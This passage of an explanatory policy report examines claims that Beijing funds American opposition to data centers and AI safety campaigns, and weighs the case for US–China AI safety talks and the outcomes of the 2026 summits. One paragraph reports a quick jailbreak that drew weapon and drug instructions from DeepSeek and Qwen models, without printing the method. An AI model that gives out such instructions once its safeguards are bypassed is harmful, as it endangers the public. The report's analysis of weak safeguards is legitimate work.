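Singham's money is separate and more closely connected to Beijing. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham gave about $278 million to six US nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Lyman also cites a 2023 New York Times investigation that found the output of Singham's network closely aligned with Chinese government positions. The anti-war group CodePink, which received roughly a quarter of its budget from organisations in the network, published an article opposing American data centers in January 2026.

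Singham may simply agree with Beijing and be spending his own money. One of the nonprofits says the money came from the sale of his company. Cotton wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". In Lyman's paper, those words come from a charge sheet that Delhi police filed in a case involving an Indian news site. A charge sheet is an accusation, so Cotton presented an unproven claim as a finding.

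At a House hearing in September, Lyman said the Singham network had affected 21 campaigns in 14 states and contributed to delays or cuts in about $23.6 billion of proposed AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). But the network may have joined campaigns that might have succeeded without it. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area by August. Lyman told the hearing, as he had written in May, that Americans also had "genuine concerns".

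NPR's story *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the idea that China pays local activists is spreading among wealthy investors "despite a lack of evidence". It describes how Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a giant data center in Utah, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, took in about $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in every other year for a decade, and made a fundraising video mocking the accusation. Linvill could not rule out that China was quietly paying influencers, but saw no need for it to do so when so many real people were already angry.

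Wired did find influencers who were offered money, but to spread the opposite message. A nonprofit called Build American AI was reportedly paying them to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). A marketing agency offered lifestyle creators with left-leaning audiences $5,000 a video and supplied sample scripts about China stealing American jobs (*The Influence Machine*). The nonprofit's money came from a political fund backed by AI executives and investors. The people involved are Americans taking part in American politics, so this isn't foreign interference, but viewers would not have known who was paying.

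### The Sanders panel

Opposing data centers is different from arguing for AI safety. A researcher who worries about losing control of AI may be happy to see data centers built under stricter rules. The posts that OpenAI and X uncovered were about issues such as electricity and tariffs, and did not warn that AI itself was dangerous.

President Trump has treated both groups as one. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he attacked people who say AI will destroy the world and that data centers harm neighbourhoods, and wrote that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. Sanders also connects the two causes. He introduced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers in March 2026 and held the panel on existential risk a month later.

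Lyman called that panel the "culmination of an influence campaign". He wrote that Sanders had invited two people tied to the Chinese government to advise on slowing American AI, and that one of them, Xue, had repeated his objections to export controls on the panel. But in the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, neither Xue nor the other Chinese speaker, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, mentioned export controls or data centers. Xue called the idea of a US–China AI race "inaccurate" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together, for example on safety standards.

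Zeng went further and supported stopping work on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people, because nobody knows how to keep it safe. That would stop Chinese labs as well as American ones. The other two speakers gave the most frightening forecasts. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the risk of AI ending civilisation was probably well above 20 percent if development continued unregulated, and David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the danger above 50 percent if nobody acted.

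The critics have a better argument when they question the speakers' independence. Xue chairs a government expert committee on AI, and Chinese state media often feature both men. When Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue described a balanced system with "weaknesses and problems here and there" and did not mention political censorship. An American audience should take this into account, but it is not evidence that Beijing arranged the event.

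Bessent wrote on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could too, and that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Xue's institute at Tsinghua described the event as a joint warning by American and Chinese scholars.

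### The slowdown calls of September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development for the sake of safety. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voiced similar views. If Beijing's plan was to frighten Americans into slowing down, these statements would have helped it greatly, and Chinese officials and state media had a clear opportunity to praise them.

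A Chinese official and a state newspaper criticized the American debate over slowing AI rather than encouraging a slowdown. When reporters asked about the debate on September 14, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "Fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought the calls for a slowdown were meant to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running", which is similar to the hawks' suspicion that China's safety talk is strategic cover.

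This counts against the idea that Beijing promotes fear of AI itself to hold back American labs. A hawk could answer that Amodei's proposal was not all to China's benefit, since he also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. A mutual slowdown would bind Chinese labs, and with tighter chip controls it could keep them in second place. Beijing might well reject that and still welcome a halt that applied only to the United States, such as a moratorium on American data centers. Guo's words were also general enough that he may have been complaining about American hostility rather than warnings of AI risk, and a spokesperson's public remarks reveal little about any covert work by contractors.

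The hawk's answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim to Beijing encouraging limits on American AI alone. Evidence for this would be Chinese state media or covert accounts campaigning for the Sanders bill or for local bans. But Lyman's examples of state media promoting local bans come from Russia's RT. The Chinese articles and posts complain about electricity prices, and OpenAI did not report that the accounts it banned had called for a moratorium.

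## Does distrust of Beijing close off cooperation on AI safety?

Most Americans who favour AI talks with China appeal to Beijing's self-interest, not its trustworthiness. They argue that some dangers from AI would hurt China too, so its government has reason to help reduce them. A terrorist group could use one country's model to attack the other's power grid. An AI system that escaped its developers' control could threaten both countries.

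On September 18, 2026, 29 House Democrats made this case in a letter to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the lawmakers asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent channel for emergencies, action to keep dangerous AI abilities from spreading to others, and contact between American and Chinese researchers.

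### Cooperation without trust

How much the two governments would need to trust each other depends on what they agree to do. If both promised not to build models above a certain level of ability, each could gain by cheating, so each would want to inspect the other. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that inspection is hard because inspectors would have to establish what a model can do while its owner keeps the design secret, and also rule out hidden data centers. McGuire is referring to the same difficulty when he says that nobody could verify a limit.

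If the two sides only exchange information about testing, there is much less to cheat on. Suppose American experts explain how they check whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Chinese developers' models become safer for everyone if they adopt the method, and the United States has lost little if they ignore it.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), broadly proposes that technical experts in the two governments keep in regular contact, without bargaining. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government thought such control wise whatever the other did, so the diplomats had to negotiate only when and how to announce it. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not press China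 to give up open-source models.

Sharing test methods can still give away useful information, as Sheehan acknowledged. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would therefore let the two sides compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or their specialist knowledge of subjects such as biology. Talks can also inform Washington about China's advances and vulnerabilities, former US officials told the South China Morning Post (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

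Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, worries that distrust could make an accident more dangerous. If a faulty AI system in one country disrupted a network in the other, officials might have little time to work out whether it was an attack, and suspicious officials would be more likely to retaliate. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests that agencies on each side start by naming an emergency contact. She criticises Washington for asking for talks on shared risks while expanding sanctions, and Beijing for asking for technical discussions without telling the public what it wants from them.

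Supporters of talks can also object that blanket suspicion leaves Beijing no way to prove the hawks wrong. McGuire faults Beijing for sending diplomats to Geneva, but if it had sent engineers, a hawk could have taken them for spies. If Washington treats every choice Beijing makes as evidence of a trick, it will miss any sincere offer.

Patell and Guest suggest a way around this problem. They discuss how the United States could reassure its rivals, but their reasoning also applies to Chinese promises. Private assurances are "cheap talk", because a government that means to break its word can give them as easily as an honest one. Actions that could hurt a government's own interests are better evidence, particularly when the harm would come from breaking its promise. By this standard, Xi's speeches on human control prove little. Hawks would have better grounds to change their minds if Beijing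 held back a popular open model that had failed a safety test, or let outsiders check its leading models. Hawks could also say in advance which actions would persuade them.

### What China does at home

China shows some signs of taking extreme risks more seriously than it did in 2024. Besides the safety association that Chinese institutions launched in 2025, Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, thought the lab's results were similar to his company's.

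Alex Colville of the China Media Project found a wide gap between official concern and actual safeguards. In late 2025 he and his colleagues got accurate instructions for making drugs, explosives and a biological weapon from DeepSeek's R1 and a Qwen model. The trick took about five minutes, and people had used it on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had since blocked it, and closed the project's accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers show that attackers got past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

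Colville blames the government's priorities. The State Council wants AI to reach 70 percent of China's economy and society within two years, and provincial governments have often ignored safety or environmental rules when Beijing demanded growth. He also quotes an expert commentary that accompanied a new safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. According to the commentary, the framework's purpose is to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad.

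That commentary is some of the most direct evidence for strategic cover, because it openly links safety rules to a commercial aim. But a rule can win customers and also make products safer, as car safety standards do. The weak safeguards Colville found are a better reason to doubt that the rules worked well.

Colville's test was informal, though, and the models are now old. CAISI's 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 had more encouraging results, but they concerned hijacking, a different weakness from the one he exploited. Colville also thought Beijing could not turn away from open source, but its October 2026 export-control proposal makes that less certain.

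Colville's main point was that poor safeguards are a reason not to let China lead on global rules. They are a weaker reason to refuse talks about testing, because an open model that will explain how to make a weapon endangers Americans whether or not their government is talking to Beijing.

### Would more pressure help?

McGuire expects a wider American lead to make Beijing more willing to accept limits on AI. Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, thinks pressure is already working. He met Communist Party advisers and directors of AI labs in China around the time of the May summit. He wrote in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that they all complained about export controls, limits on renting chips remotely and trade blacklists, in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk.

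Beall took this request as a sign that American policy had given Washington leverage. But one conversation is evidence against that reading. When he remarked that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who believes arms control worked out badly for the Soviets may see an American safety proposal as a way to keep China behind, and tighter chip controls would reinforce that suspicion.

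American experts were already arguing about this in May, Domino Theory reported. Bessent doubted that Beijing would be having the same discussions if China were the one far ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, said that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, thought that publicly blaming Chinese progress on theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations went further, suggesting that Washington consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact. McGuire and Singer reject that trade.

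Chinese specialists mostly want talks on equal terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules on AI risk that Washington defines alone. She is one of several experts quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks.

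Patell and Guest raise the more alarming possibility that a country far enough ahead in AI could overpower all its rivals for good. Some researchers think it could, though nobody knows. A government that feared this outcome might attack the leading country before it gained that power, or take more risks with its own AI to keep up.

A large American lead also creates a problem for the bargain McGuire has in mind, in which Beijing would accept limits in return for American ones. The further ahead the United States was, the less China could do if Washington later broke its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because a country may not keep a commitment once it has become much stronger.

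This is a theory about how states behave, and Patell and Guest offer no evidence that Beijing is considering an attack. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely one is. They also think reassurance would be easier if China were unsure that the United States could gain such an advantage, or would want to use it. McGuire's policy could therefore be safer if Washington paired it with credible promises about how it would use its lead.

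### Who in Washington wants talks?

Beall shows that someone can favour both pressure and talks. He went to China as a sceptic of broad cooperation and still wants tighter export controls. He proposes a "competition floor", above which the United States would compete as hard as it can on chips, models and market share. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised AI and AI that escapes control, however badly the rest of the relationship was going. He asked only that the May summit produce a sentence acknowledging shared risk and a designated official on each side. McGuire's narrow dialogue is structured in much the same way.

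The senators who spoke to Semafor in May did not divide by party either. Lankford, the Republican who supported talks, thought the two leading AI powers would face the same threats to their cultures and needed some kind of international agreement. Blumenthal, a Democrat, was the most doubtful about talks.

The organised appeals for an agreement, however, came from Democrats. Days after the House letter, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause in developing it, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). A pause would go far beyond the exchange of information that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, and it would have to be verified, which nobody yet knows how to do. Prominent Republicans have put more stress on the American lead. In June, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and Representative Brian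 Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China was eroding it, according to Quaggin's *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (2026).

Moolenaar urged Trump to take a tough line with Xi on the same day that the House Democrats sent their letter, warning against concessions and asking for tighter technology restrictions (The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026)). In November he welcomed Trump's efforts to build a relationship with Xi, but said the Chinese Communist Party "would just love dialogue dialogue dialogue and just keep doing their thing" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026)). He was speaking of dialogue in general, and unlike McGuire, he worries more that talks will waste time than that they will give away technology.

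### What the 2026 meetings produced

After Trump and Xi agreed in May to open an official AI dialogue, Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on September 21 that Chinese and American officials had discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the discussion the first AI dialogue and noted that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

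McGuire, like MacCarthy and Schonander, had wanted to keep AI safety separate from disputes over chips. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations made that harder. Bessent, who led the US side on trade, also worked on the proposed channel for AI incidents at those meetings.

The Washington summit ended with an agreement to set up the channel and hold the next round of the dialogue in November. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same two results in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI. The channel resembles one of the House Democrats' four requests, but neither government said which incidents would call for an alert, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By mid-November they had also not said who would staff the channel, according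 to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent instead announced that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

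If Beijing confirms this, the agreement will go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and will count against McGuire's prediction that the two countries would not give up any other military use of AI. But in Xinhua's account of the meeting, carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls only for coordination on AI risks and for human control, without mentioning the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

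It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. It was still due on November 17, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the report of Bessent's remarks mentions a separate meeting of experts.

Washington did not publicly trade chips for any of these promises. The Trump administration had approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January, before the May agreement. In November, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few.

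On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Remote access was one of the loopholes McGuire wanted closed. Moolenaar welcomed the rule in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). In a television interview published two days later, he called for Congress to write chip controls into law so they would outlast the current administration (Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026)). He supported Trump's meetings with foreign leaders and mentioned the risk of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

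The timing is a rough test of Xiao's warning about new restrictions just before talks. Beijing threatened countermeasures, but Xi still greeted Trump at the airport and the summit went ahead. So American distrust has not prevented meetings, and the hawks' fear that Washington would trade chips for them has not come true so far.

The pressure may not be why Beijing took part. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws that could help attackers in any country. Beijing also had economic reasons to keep the summit friendly. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within the administration and see Trump as their best hope of avoiding more (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests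 Ties* (2026)).

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Garcia Herrero thinks Beijing needs to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls. A promise on AI safety could become part of that bargaining.
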